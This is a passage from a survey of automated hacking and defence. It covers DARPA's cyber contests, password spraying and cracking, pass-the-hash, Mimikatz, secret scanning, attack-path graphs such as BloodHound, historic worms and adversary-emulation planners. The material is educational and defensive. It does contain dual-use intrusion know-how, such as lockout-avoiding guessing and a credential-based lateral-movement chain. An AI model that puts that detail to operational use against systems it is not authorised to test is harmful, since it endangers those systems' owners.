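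The technology's uses were clearer when it worked with people. The group behind Mechanical Phish also had human players at DEF CON, and its system monitored how they used each program. The system used their inputs as starting points to reach parts of the software it could not reach alone. It found more than half of the combined team's flaws this way.

### What the simplified system left out

The contest programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA designed for the contest. A program requests services from its operating system through system calls, and analysing the program symbolically requires a description of what each call does. Writing these descriptions is tedious, and Linux has more than 300 system calls. DECREE spared the teams much of this work because it had only seven, which let a program send, receive and wait for data, obtain and release memory, get random numbers, and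 stop.

DECREE also removed most of what an intruder does after the first exploit. None of its seven system calls opens a file, starts another program or connects to another machine, so a system could win the contest without finding a credential or pivoting. Under DECREE, machine W in the example network would have no script with a password to read and no way to contact F.

The contest's programs were easier to analyse than commercial software. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues described them as self-contained, mostly small and nearly all compiled without the optimisations that make code harder to follow. The researchers doubted that their method of rewriting programs would work well on large, complex software. They compared the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert rather than a city.

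### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA moved to real software in its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The entrants were again fully automatic because the rules banned human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source projects. They had to prove that each flaw existed and write a patch, but they did not attack one another.

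The teams still used some methods from 2016. The programme manager, Andrew Carney, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had used language models alongside traditional dynamic analysis, which examines a program while it runs, and static analysis, which examines its code.

At the semifinal in 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found a real bug in SQLite3, a widely used database. For the final, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

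| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Early reports of the final gave 77% and 61% because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total to 63. The percentages combine the results of all seven finalists, so they do not show how well any one system did. The software also changed, from five projects in the semifinal to 28 in the final.

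The 18 real flaws are stronger evidence that the systems could find something new, because nobody had planted them. The maintainers of one project had independently discovered one of them at about the same time. Twelve of the flaws were in Java programs and six were in C programs. The teams supplied 11 patches for the Java flaws but none for the C flaws, according to DARPA's closing slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

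According to the same slides, the final round cost $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The total works out to about $152 per successful task, such as a proof or a patch. Mayhem's $21 per exploit can't fairly be compared with this, because it covers only computing time on mostly small programs and doesn't include repairs.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress since 2016 is due to language models. The 2016 and 2025 contests used different software and scoring, and the 2025 systems worked on source code instead of compiled programs. DARPA's published totals also do not separate the flaws that a language model found from those a fuzzer would have found without one. Models have improved a good deal since August 2025, so the 2025 results probably understate what a similar system could do at the end of 2026.

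## Finding and reusing credentials, 1997 to 2019

An attacker with a valid password does not need a software flaw, because the machine lets the attacker in just as it would the password's owner. Patching does not prevent this, since the software is working as intended. The attacker uses valid passwords to get into F, A and D on the example network.

To automate this kind of attack, a program has to find credentials and work out which machines each one opens. Password crackers and secret scanners find credentials, while Heat-ray and BloodHound map what an attacker could do with them.

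### Guessing passwords

Many devices and databases come with a standard password that owners are supposed to change, but some never do. Lists of these passwords are public, so a program can try them without knowing much about the target. It can do the same with the passwords people choose most often. One of the openings MulVAL missed in the Swedish test was an account with a blank or easily guessed password.

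Guessing passwords on a live system is slow and leaves traces in its logs. Many organisations also lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Suppose accounts lock after five failures, and 1% of employees use each of the five most common passwords. Trying all five on one account works about 5% of the time and otherwise locks the account. Trying one of them on each of 300 accounts finds at least one match with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and locks nobody out. A program that guesses passwords therefore has to count its failures on each account.

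### Cracking stolen hashes

An attacker who has a copy of a system's password hashes can guess passwords without contacting the system again, so wrong guesses don't register as failed logins. A cracking program hashes each guess and compares the result with the stolen hashes. In 1997 the hacker group L0pht released L0phtCrack, which tested Windows passwords this way, using both dictionary words and exhaustive search.

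If a password has *L* characters, each from a set of *C*, and the program makes *r* guesses per second, trying every possibility takes

*T = Cᴸ / r*

seconds. On average, the program finds a randomly chosen password in half that time. The table assumes ten billion guesses per second, which a modern graphics processor can manage if the hash is a simple one.

| What the program tries | Number of guesses | Time |
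|---|---|---|
| Every password of 8 lower-case letters | 26⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 21 seconds |
| Every password of 8 keyboard characters | 95⁸ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 days |
| Every password of 12 keyboard characters | 95¹² ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.7 million years |
| 10 million words and common passwords, with 1,000 variations of each | 10¹⁰ | 1 second |

Password cracking often works because many people choose a word and add a year or an exclamation mark, so even a long password may be among the first ten billion guesses.

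Defenders can make each guess take longer by using a deliberately slow hash. At 10,000 guesses per second, the word list in the last row would take about 12 days instead of one second. Defenders can also add a salt, a random value that differs for each password, before hashing. An attacker then has to repeat the work for every password, rather than calculate a large table of hashes once and use it against many systems.

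### Logging in with the hash itself

A long random password defeats cracking, but an attacker on a Windows network may not need to crack anything. In NTLM, an older Windows login method, the server sends the user's computer a random number. The computer combines this number with the hash of the user's password and returns the result, which the server checks. This keeps the password off the network, but the calculation uses only the hash, so anyone who has the hash can log in without learning the password.

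Paul Ashton published the technique known as pass-the-hash in 1997. He had modified Samba, a free program for using Windows file shares from other systems, to accept a password's hash in place of the password. The hash stays the same until the user changes the password, so a stolen one can remain useful for months. For about a decade the technique was awkward to use because it depended on programs like Samba that supported only some Windows functions. In 2008 Hernan Ochoa released a toolkit that made it work with ordinary Windows programs. The toolkit could also collect the hashes of people who had logged in to a compromised machine, including administrators of the whole network.

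Windows keeps password hashes in memory so that a user who types a password once in the morning can open files on several servers without typing it again. The hashes prove the user's identity to those servers, so an attacker with full control of the computer can use them too.

### Mimikatz and the change in Microsoft's advice

The French programmer Benjamin Delpy found that Windows often kept the password itself in memory, encrypted, together with the key to decrypt it. He told Microsoft in 2011. Microsoft replied that an attacker would need to have compromised the machine already. That was true, but on a network, the password of an administrator who has logged in to one compromised machine may give access to hundreds of others.

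In May 2011 Delpy released Mimikatz, a program that recovered these passwords. Later that year unknown hackers used it to get administrator credentials at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy within a month, according to the NCSC's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools*. Mimikatz has since become a standard tool for criminals, state-sponsored groups and penetration testers, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 used it to spread.

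Microsoft changed its position as attacks on its customers increased. A Microsoft blogger signing as Roger wrote in *Mitigating Pass the Hash Attacks* that the company had published a paper of advice because many recent targeted attacks had used the technique. In 2014, *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2*, a second paper by Jungles, Simos and colleagues, told defenders to "assume breach", meaning that they should expect an attacker to get into some machine and limit what that attacker can do next. It also said that attackers see a network as a graph of computers and accounts, in which each stolen credential adds connections.

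Microsoft added several protections to Windows during these years, and each left something for an attacker to use.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Windows no longer keeps readable passwords in memory by default (from Windows 8.1) | Recovering the password itself | Hashes and other proofs of identity |
| Windows clears credentials from memory when a user logs off | Stealing the credentials of people who have left | The credentials of people still logged in |
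| A free Microsoft tool, LAPS, manages a separate local administrator password for each machine | Using one machine's local administrator password on another | Accounts that are valid across the network |
| Administrators can restrict a powerful account to certain machines | Exposing that account on an ordinary workstation | The machines where the account still logs in |

CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* notes that an attacker with administrator rights can also reverse the first of these changes. Windows 10 added Credential Guard, which isolates credentials from the rest of the operating system, so controlling Windows is no longer enough to read them. Jungles and colleagues did not expect any single feature to solve the problem, because much of it comes from how people work. For example, if an administrator logs in to every workstation to fix printers, each one may expose a credential for the whole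 network.

### How secret scanners work

Credentials also end up in files. Programmers often write a password into the code so that a program can log in to another system at night, when nobody is there to type it, as in the script on W. Secret scanners search files for such credentials, usually by looking for known formats or for strings that appear random.

Searching by format works well for API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services, because some companies begin all their keys with the same characters. Amazon's access key identifiers, for instance, consist of "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A random string of capital letters and digits starts with "AKIA" about once in 1.7 million (36⁴) cases, so a match is very likely to be a real identifier.

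Other credentials have no such marker, so scanners measure randomness instead, usually by Shannon entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the *i*-th distinct character's share of the string. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. In a string of 16 different characters, each has a share of 1/16, so the entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits per character. The following strings are invented.

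| String | What it is | Entropy per character |
|---|---|---|
| 3f9a0c7e5b1d8246 | An access key | 4.00 bits |
| backup_2019 | The name of a folder | 3.46 bits |
| Summer2019! | A password | 3.28 bits |

A scanner that flags everything above 3.8 bits finds the key but misses the password. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 bits catches the password, but also flags the folder name and many other harmless strings. No threshold can flag the password without also flagging the folder name, because the folder name has higher entropy. Even a string that looks as random as the key may not be secret, since software contains many random-looking strings, such as checksums and version identifiers, that are harmless.

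A password that someone chose to be easy to remember scores low on entropy, so an entropy scanner is often least likely to find the passwords that are easiest to guess.

### Leaked secrets on GitHub

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, measured how many secrets programmers had accidentally published on GitHub. They searched only for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private cryptographic key, all of which have distinctive formats. They excluded passwords because a password can be almost any string in almost any kind of file.

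"How Bad Can It Git?" (2019) searched files newly published on GitHub for nearly six months, from October 2017 to April 2018, as well as a snapshot of 2.3 billion older files. Every string in the format of a known type of key then went through three filters. The first rejected strings whose entropy was unusual for that type of key. The second rejected strings that contained a common English word of at least five letters, and the third rejected those with a sequence such as "XXXX" or "ABCD", which usually indicates a made-up example. Entropy works better as a filter than as the main test, because it only has to distinguish real keys from strings that look like them.

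The search found 201,642 different strings with the right format, and about 99% of the matches passed the filters. Google API keys were the most common. For ethical reasons, Meli and colleagues never tried to use a key, so they could not tell how many still worked. They examined 240 of the strings in context and estimated that 89% of the total were sensitive, meaning their owners had exposed them unintentionally and at some risk. Many of the rest were keys made for testing software.

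Some services require a second piece of information along with the key, so a key leaked alone should be less useful. In the newly published files, that information was within five lines of the key at least 80% of the time. None of the RSA private keys was password-protected.

Owners had little time to correct a mistake, because a new file typically appeared in GitHub's search results within 20 seconds. About 6% of the secrets disappeared within an hour of being found, but 81% were still there after 16 days. Even deleted secrets stayed in the project's history, where anyone could look them up. Experienced programmers were about as likely to leak secrets as beginners. The leaked secrets included what seemed to be Amazon credentials for a government agency's website.

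Meli and colleagues also ran their collection through TruffleHog, a scanner that programmers use to check their own projects. It detected only 25% of the secrets in the newly published files and 29% of those in the snapshot. Its entropy test found all of these, and its list of formats would have found even fewer. The comparison put TruffleHog at a disadvantage because it used only secrets that the researchers' own patterns had found. It also did not count false alarms. Still, it shows how much a scanner depends on its list of formats, since a program with the right patterns found the same keys easily.

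The problem has grown since then. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and up from 11 million in 2021. Code written with AI assistants was twice as likely to contain a secret, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its totals are not comparable with those of the 2019 study, which looked for only 19 kinds of secret. But 30% of the 109 developers surveyed in *Pushed by Accident* had also come across leaked secrets.

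### The identity snowball

In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon of Microsoft introduced the term "identity snowball" for an attack that starts on one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other machines, and then repeats the process from those machines. The attack needs no software flaw after the first machine. It works even with Kerberos, the more modern Windows login system, because Kerberos also lets a computer act for a user who has logged in.

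Heat-ray represents the danger as a graph of machines, accounts and groups of accounts. Each link means that whoever controls one item can control another:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in there
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account or a group to a machine on which it has administrator rights

If a path in this graph leads from one machine to another, an attacker who takes over the first can take over the second. Unlike MulVAL's graphs of software flaws, the graph requires no vulnerability scan. It is built from login records and lists of permissions, which are usually more reliable than scan results.

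Dunagan and colleagues tested Heat-ray on eight and a half days of data from one large organisation, collected in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes and 4.5 million links. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had used during that time, and calculated that an attacker starting from any of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

This calculation assumed that people would keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker could wait for them to return. For 100 machines, the researchers therefore assumed instead that a credential disappears immediately after each login and that the login never happens again. An attacker starting from a typical machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

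### Choosing which links to remove

A defender can stop a snowball by removing links, for instance by taking administrator rights away from a group, but it is hard to know which of millions of links to remove. Heat-ray looks for a sparse cut, a small set of links whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. It estimates the benefit of removing a link by counting how many of the shortest paths between machines run through it. To save time, it counts paths from a random sample of starting points, which takes about a minute.

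Administrators can't remove some important links because people need them to do their jobs. Heat-ray therefore shows its proposed removals to an administrator, who accepts or rejects them. It uses machine learning to estimate from these answers which other links the administrator would be willing to remove, and then makes new proposals.

The number of dangerous starting machines in a sample of 1,000 fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten. By then Heat-ray had made 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable, and the whole process had taken less than three hours. Much of the early improvement came from removing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members and from changing scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. Later rounds mostly concerned administrators who logged in to more machines than they needed to.

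Simpler rules did worse, even though they could make at least as many proposals.

| Method | Dangerous starting machines out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit each powerful account to one machine | 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from groups with many members and rights on many machines | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Heat-ray assesses each account or group by its position in the whole network, whereas the simple rules assess each one in isolation. The machine learning contributed less than the search for cuts. Without the learning, the number of dangerous machines was on average 21% higher in the middle rounds, but only 3% higher in the first two, when the best changes were obvious.

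The researchers calculated the 96% reduction rather than measuring it by attacking the network before and after the changes. They decided which proposals were acceptable using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators, and their data came from that organisation alone. They tested the simple rules the same way, so the comparison with those rules is stronger evidence than the percentage itself.

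### BloodHound

Heat-ray was a research system for defenders, while attackers and testers still found their way through networks by hand. The abstract of *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, a 2016 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes the routine of collecting credentials, seeing which new machines they open, moving there and starting again. Testers could see their whole route only after reaching the goal, and it might not have been the shortest.

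The talk introduced BloodHound, a free program by Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder. It collects information about who belongs to which group, who has administrator rights where, and who is logged in on which machine. It stores this in a graph database and searches for paths to a chosen target. In Robbins's example, Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator on Mary's, so Bob can effectively control Mary's computer too, although nobody intended to give him that right.

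The search program starts from an account or machine and marks everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on until it reaches the target. This finds the path with the fewest links, and it is quick even on a large network because the program examines each link only once. But the shortest path is not always the easiest one, as Phillips and Swiler's weighted graphs had shown in 1998.

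In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins says BloodHound does in seconds what used to take days or weeks. This is a developer's own estimate, but it is plausible because the task consisted largely of looking up rights one machine at a time. Robbins quotes the Microsoft security researcher John Lambert, who wrote in 2015: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Defenders soon used BloodHound as well, since the attack paths it finds show administrators what to fix.

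The first version of BloodHound had only three types of node and three types of link. In *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*, a podcast from SpecterOps, the company behind the program, BloodHound's creators stress that it maps relationships that already exist and does not create attack paths. At first a person had to carry out the steps, but by June 2017 other developers had released programs that followed BloodHound's paths automatically, as Beery (2017) reports in *The Industrial Revolution Of Lateral Movement*. Together, these tools could plan and carry out a chain of logins with little human help, provided that the chain used only links in the graph.

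### The path through the example network

Because of that condition, Heat-ray and the first version of BloodHound would have included only the last of the three links in the example network's path from W through F and A to D.

| Link | Reason for it | In the graph? | Change that removes it | Machines from which an attacker can still reach D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W to F | The password in the script | No | Remove the password from the script | F and A |
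| F to A | The shared local administrator password | No | Give every machine its own password | A |
| A to D | The network administrator's login on A | Yes | Have that administrator log in only on a secure machine | None |

Both programs would show that whoever controls A can control D. They could also show that the script's account has administrator rights on F. But neither would record that the account's password is in a file on W, or that F and A have the same local administrator password. A defender looking for a path from W to D would find one only if someone added the missing facts by hand.

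Once those facts are in the graph, removing any one of the three links stops an attacker who starts on W from reaching D. Keeping the administrator off A protects D best, because it also stops attackers who start on F or A. Heat-ray is designed to limit the damage from any starting point, so it would count the shortest paths through each link and select the link from F to A. That link is on four of them (W to A, W to D, F to A and F to D), while each of the other two is on three. Giving every machine its own local administrator password would remove the link from F to A and break up the network most, but it would leave D exposed to anyone who got into A by another route, such as a malicious email.

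The link to D also disappears when the administrator logs off A, so a tester who arrives later may have to wait for the next login.

### What the tools left to people

These tools automated much of the work, including guessing common passwords, cracking hashes, finding keys with known formats and planning a route through thousands of accounts. Most of the tasks they could not do required understanding what a piece of text meant.

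The password in W's script is one such case. A scanner can look for a label such as "password", but the script may list only a server's address, an account name and a third string, all unlabelled. A person who reads the line knows that the third string is the password, even if it looks like an ordinary word. A scanner that relies on formats or entropy may miss it.

The tester then has to work out where the password applies. In W's script, the address on the same line shows this. Nothing on F indicates that its local administrator password also works on A, but an experienced tester tries it there, knowing that companies often set up many machines from one template. A program can follow that rule too. Rules are harder to write for a password in an old email, or for one that ends in "2018" and has stopped working because its owner now uses "2019".

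Trying every possible login is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. Suppose W contains 12 strings that might be passwords, and the network has 30 accounts and three other machines. Testing every combination would take 12 × 30 × 3 = 1,080 logins, or 36 for each account, while a tester who had read the script would need one. If accounts lock after five failures, the program would lock out most of the company's staff, which would alert the defenders and could stop people from working.

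## Worms and scripted adversary emulation, 1988 to 2022

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another by following rules its author wrote in advance, without human direction once it starts. The Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017 were not authorised tests, but they show how much a fixed script can achieve. Both combined software flaws with guessed or stolen credentials and infected thousands of machines within hours. Security teams have since built tools that replay attackers' known behaviour under supervision, and these also follow steps written in advance.

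### The Morris worm

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research centres. According to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1989), the first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and the worm had infected thousands of machines by early morning. It was the first virus-like program to spread over a network automatically.

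The worm had four ways into a machine. Two of them exploited flaws in common UNIX programs, one that delivered email and one that looked up information about users. The other two were guessing passwords and abusing a feature that let people log in from a trusted machine without a password.

Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, describes how the worm guessed passwords. Any user could read the file of password hashes, so the worm could test its guesses without logging in. It tried an empty password, then variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. The worm then searched the user's files for other machines where that person had an account, and tried the same password there. Viggiani found that in 2013 automated testing tools still did not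 normally reuse passwords this way.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The press figure of 6,000 apparently came from applying MIT's infection rate of 10% to the whole internet. GAO reports that a Harvard researcher who asked other users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm slowed machines until some crashed, but it did not delete or change any files.

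The worm overloaded machines because of a badly chosen rule. Each new copy was supposed to check whether another copy was already running, and if so, one of the two would eventually stop. But one copy in seven skipped the check and never stopped, so a machine that caught the worm 70 times would end up with about ten permanent copies. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine rose to more than ten times its normal level within about an hour.

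The worm also repeated attacks that could not work. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in 12 hours, although none of its machines was vulnerable. The user lookup program had the same flaw on Sun and VAX computers, but Morris had included attack code only for the VAX, so on a Sun the attack only crashed the program. According to Spafford, someone could have written the missing code within hours. A human intruder might have added it that night, but the worm could not write new code.

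University programmers stopped the worm by taking apart copies of it and publishing fixes. A group at Berkeley had temporary measures ready by 5 a.m. The first patch covered only the email program, and staff at Purdue University found that the worm reinfected patched machines through the lookup program. Many sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them but delayed the fixes. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, posted a warning with instructions at 3:34 a.m., but it took more than a day to get through the overloaded network. Most machines were back online by 8 November. A court later sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

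### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, but victims had no realistic way to recover their files, even if they paid. A US grand jury later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

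The attackers delivered the worm through updates to M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. They had broken into its maker's systems by 14 April. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) describes the two main ways the worm spread from there. The first, which was more effective in most cases, was to steal credentials from a machine's memory with a modified version of Mimikatz, then log in to other machines with ordinary Windows administration tools. The second was to use EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked.

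Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, more than three months earlier, but the worm infected patched machines too. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) explain in *Pirates without Borders* that it could use the exploit to enter an unpatched machine, take the passwords it found there and log in to patched machines with them. A company that had left one machine unpatched could therefore lose many others.

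The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how the worm crippled the company's offices and ports around the world within minutes. It paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports, and staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network. By then the worm had disabled nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled who could log in where, as D does in the example network. These servers were designed to restore one another, so at least one had to survive. One in Ghana did, because a power cut had taken its office offline. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

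Estimates of the total damage vary widely:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | $1.8 billion | The reported costs of eight listed companies, added up |
| Crosignani and colleagues | $7.3 billion | Losses of those companies' customers |
| Irregular Warfare Initiative | $4.9 billion | Losses that companies have made public |
| White House | $10 billion | Total damage |

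The White House figure is quoted most often, but the Irregular Warfare Initiative could trace only about half of it to public records. Sources disagree even about single companies, with figures for FedEx ranging from $400 million to $1 billion.

The number of infected machines is also uncertain. Microsoft (2017) reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the worm, followed by infections in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives a total of fewer than 20,000, based on data that Windows computers send to Microsoft. That total is hard to reconcile with the 49,000 computers that Maersk alone rebuilt. Maersk may have rebuilt some of them as a precaution, but Microsoft's data probably also missed many infected machines.

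Several things limited the worm's spread. Symantec's researchers told eWeek that most computers already had the patch, and that the worm searched mainly for local addresses, whereas the WannaCry worm of the previous month had searched the whole internet. The security company Fox-IT also expected it to spread quickly inside a network but rarely beyond it. The worm restarted each machine after a delay, and a machine it had made unusable could not infect others.

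Microsoft had only seconds to decide but disconnected all of Ukraine from its network in time, according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Maersk's IT executives had warned of outdated software and too few barriers between parts of the network, but the company never carried out a planned redesign.

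### Why a fixed script was enough

Both worms attacked large numbers of similar machines. GAO quotes an estimate that about three-quarters of the computers on the internet in 1988 ran some version of UNIX. The Morris worm could run on only two types of computer, but there were thousands of them. In 2017, most company networks ran Windows and let the same administrators log in to many machines, so NotPetya could use one method of stealing credentials almost everywhere.

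The worms also didn't need to reach any particular machine. Suppose each copy of a worm attacks 200 machines and gets into 1% of them. Each copy produces two new copies on average, so after ten rounds the newest generation has about 1,000 copies, if enough uninfected machines remain. A tester who used the same script against one chosen machine would have a 1% chance of getting in.

For the same reason, patches can stop a worm without reaching every machine. If they reduce the success rate to 0.4%, each copy produces only 0.8 new copies on average, and the outbreak dies out.

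Neither worm had to stay hidden for long. Administrators noticed the Morris worm within hours because their machines slowed down, and NotPetya displayed a ransom demand. A red team that was noticed this quickly would fail its exercise. NotPetya's creators also had little control over whom it hit, since its victims included the Russian state-owned companies Rosneft and Gazprom.

On the example network, how far a worm gets depends on where it starts. Suppose it tries known exploits, extracts the credentials that Windows stores, and tries each credential on every machine it can reach. From the internet, it takes over W and stops there, because the password for F is in a script that it doesn't read. If it arrives on F in a software update, as NotPetya might have, it extracts the local administrator's credential, logs in to A, takes the network administrator's credentials and logs in to D. It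 does this without a map of the network or any information that D is important.

### Adversary emulation

In adversary emulation, a security team repeats the known behaviour of a real attacker, with authorisation, to see whether an organisation's defences prevent or detect it. To model the attack, analysts first read reports about a group of attackers, such as the criminal group FIN6, and match its actions to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then configure a tool to carry out those techniques in a suitable order. *Automatic Mapping of Unstructured Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) notes that people still did this planning, which took a lot of skill and time.

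*Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (2016), by Applebaum and colleagues at MITRE, argues that few organisations can use red teams consistently because the exercises are expensive, hard to repeat and dependent on scarce experts. It proposes automating what a red team does after breaking in. Intruders inside a network often use stolen credentials and the system's normal functions, but most planning research at the time was about exploits.

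This research led to Caldera, a free tool that starts from a foothold on one machine. A small program on that machine receives instructions from a central server, runs them and returns the output. Caldera was meant to work without a description of the network, since defenders rarely have a complete one.

### How Caldera chooses an action

Every action in Caldera has requirements and effects, as in classical planning. For example, copying a file to another machine requires control of a source machine and a shared folder connecting the two. The effect is a new file on the second machine, which a later action may need.

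A classical planner also needs to know in advance what each action might reveal. This is feasible for a vulnerability scan, which can find only the flaws on its list. Taking credentials from a machine is less predictable. It may produce nothing, credentials that work immediately, credentials that don't work anywhere yet, or accounts the program has never encountered. According to *Automated Adversary Emulation*, this unpredictability makes a complete plan almost impossible, so the program should alternate between planning and acting.

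Caldera therefore builds several short plans from the actions whose requirements are currently met, executes only the first action of the best plan, and then plans again with whatever it has learned. It scores a plan by giving each action *aᵢ* a reward *R(aᵢ)* and dividing that reward by the action's position in the plan:

*S = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n*

Suppose that listing machines is worth 1 point, taking credentials 2, and logging in to another machine 6. A plan with the actions in that order scores 1 + 2/2 + 6/3 = 4. If the program already has a machine to log in to, it can list machines last, for a score of 2 + 6/2 + 1/3 = 5.3. It would choose the second plan, because valuable actions add more to the score when they come early.

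The program also has to convert the output of each action into facts that it can use. It does this with parsers, small pieces of code that look for text in an expected format. If a parser finds an account name and a password, it records them as a credential, which may meet the requirements of another action. On the example network, starting from W, the chain could work like this:

| Action | What it requires | Fact that the parser records |
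|---|---|---|
| Search the files on W | Control of W | The account and password for F |
| Log in to F | A credential and a reachable machine | Control of F |
| Extract the credentials on F | Administrator rights on F | The local administrator's credential |
| Log in to A | A credential and a reachable machine | Control of A |
| Extract the credentials on A | Administrator rights on A | The network administrator's credentials |
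| Log in to D | A credential and a reachable machine | Control of D |

An attack graph of this network needs six credential facts as input, but the program discovers them as it runs. The same two general actions, extracting credentials and logging in, also work on machines that its developers did not know about.

The first step is the most likely to fail. If the password in W's script has no label, a parser that looks for one will miss it, as a secret scanner might. The search succeeds and its output reaches the server, but the parser records no credential, so the requirements for logging in to F are not met and the chain ends at W. The developers can write another parser for this format, but it will not help with other unfamiliar formats.

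### Results from the simulator and the laboratory

Applebaum and colleagues first tested their planner in a simulated network. The planner began with one foothold and no information about other machines or accounts. To choose each action, it generated many plausible versions of the rest of the network and found the best next action for each. It then took the action that was best in the most versions.

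The planner did better than both a program that went through its actions in a fixed order and a greedy program that picked each action without planning. Planning therefore helped, even though the planner had to guess much of what lay ahead. A 2017 version that made only small guesses, such as who might administer a machine it had already found, did considerably better still.

These results come from a simulator with only two kinds of object, machines and accounts. Caldera's model had 15 kinds, and the researchers found both methods too slow for it. They gave Caldera a simpler planner, which assumes a search will find one new object and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. With ten possible actions at each step, looking five steps ahead could mean considering 100,000 plans, so the planner works only for fairly small problems.

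With this planner, Caldera took over entire laboratory networks. *Automated Adversary Emulation* describes the planner as more adaptable than the fixed sequence of stages Caldera had used before, but acknowledges that the team had not tested it rigorously. The planner could not reliably work towards a particular machine. It tended to take valuable actions as soon as they became available, and in this respect it was more like a worm than a red team with an agreed target.

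### Other tools for replaying attacks

Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests that each carry out one technique. According to *Bounty Hunter* (2025), it covers 14 of the 15 tactics in ATT&CK but has no planner, so a person or another program has to put the tests in order. It suits defenders who want to check whether their monitoring detects a particular technique. Infection Monkey concentrates on breaking in and lateral movement, spreading through a network much as a worm would to show how far an intruder could get.

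Enoch, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *HARMer*, combined an attack graph with real exploits. Their program scans a network, works out the possible paths to a target, ranks them and uses Metasploit to carry out the attack. One ranking method prefers the shortest path and, if several are equally short, the one with the highest risk:

*Risk = p₁ × I₁ + p₂ × I₂ + … + pₙ × Iₙ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of a successful attack on machine *i*, and *Iᵢ* is the harm that attack would cause. If the attack on any machine along a path fails, the program abandons that path and tries another. In another method, the program considers only the machines adjacent to the one it controls and picks the easiest to exploit, so it needs no map of the whole network.

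Enoch and colleagues demonstrated HARMer on data from seven Windows machines in a university network, and ran further experiments on Amazon's cloud service. Their firewall rules left six possible routes to the target machine, the shortest of which passed through only one other machine. But HARMer depends on a vulnerability scanner, as MulVAL does, and has no equivalent of Caldera's credential facts, so on the example network it would stop at W. The researchers automated only the attack and left the defence for later.

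Commercial breach-and-attack simulation products repeatedly run selected attacks on a customer's network and report which ones the defences blocked or detected. Bort, whose company SCYTHE sells such a product, gives a reason for limiting it to behaviour after the break-in in his slide presentation *Adversarial Emulation*. He argues that there are endless ways to exploit software, but that intruders can communicate and act in only a limited number of ways once inside. This is a sensible basis for testing detection, but a less convincing one for finding every route through a network, because a short list of techniques can still produce output in countless forms, as the script on W shows.

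### Control and its price

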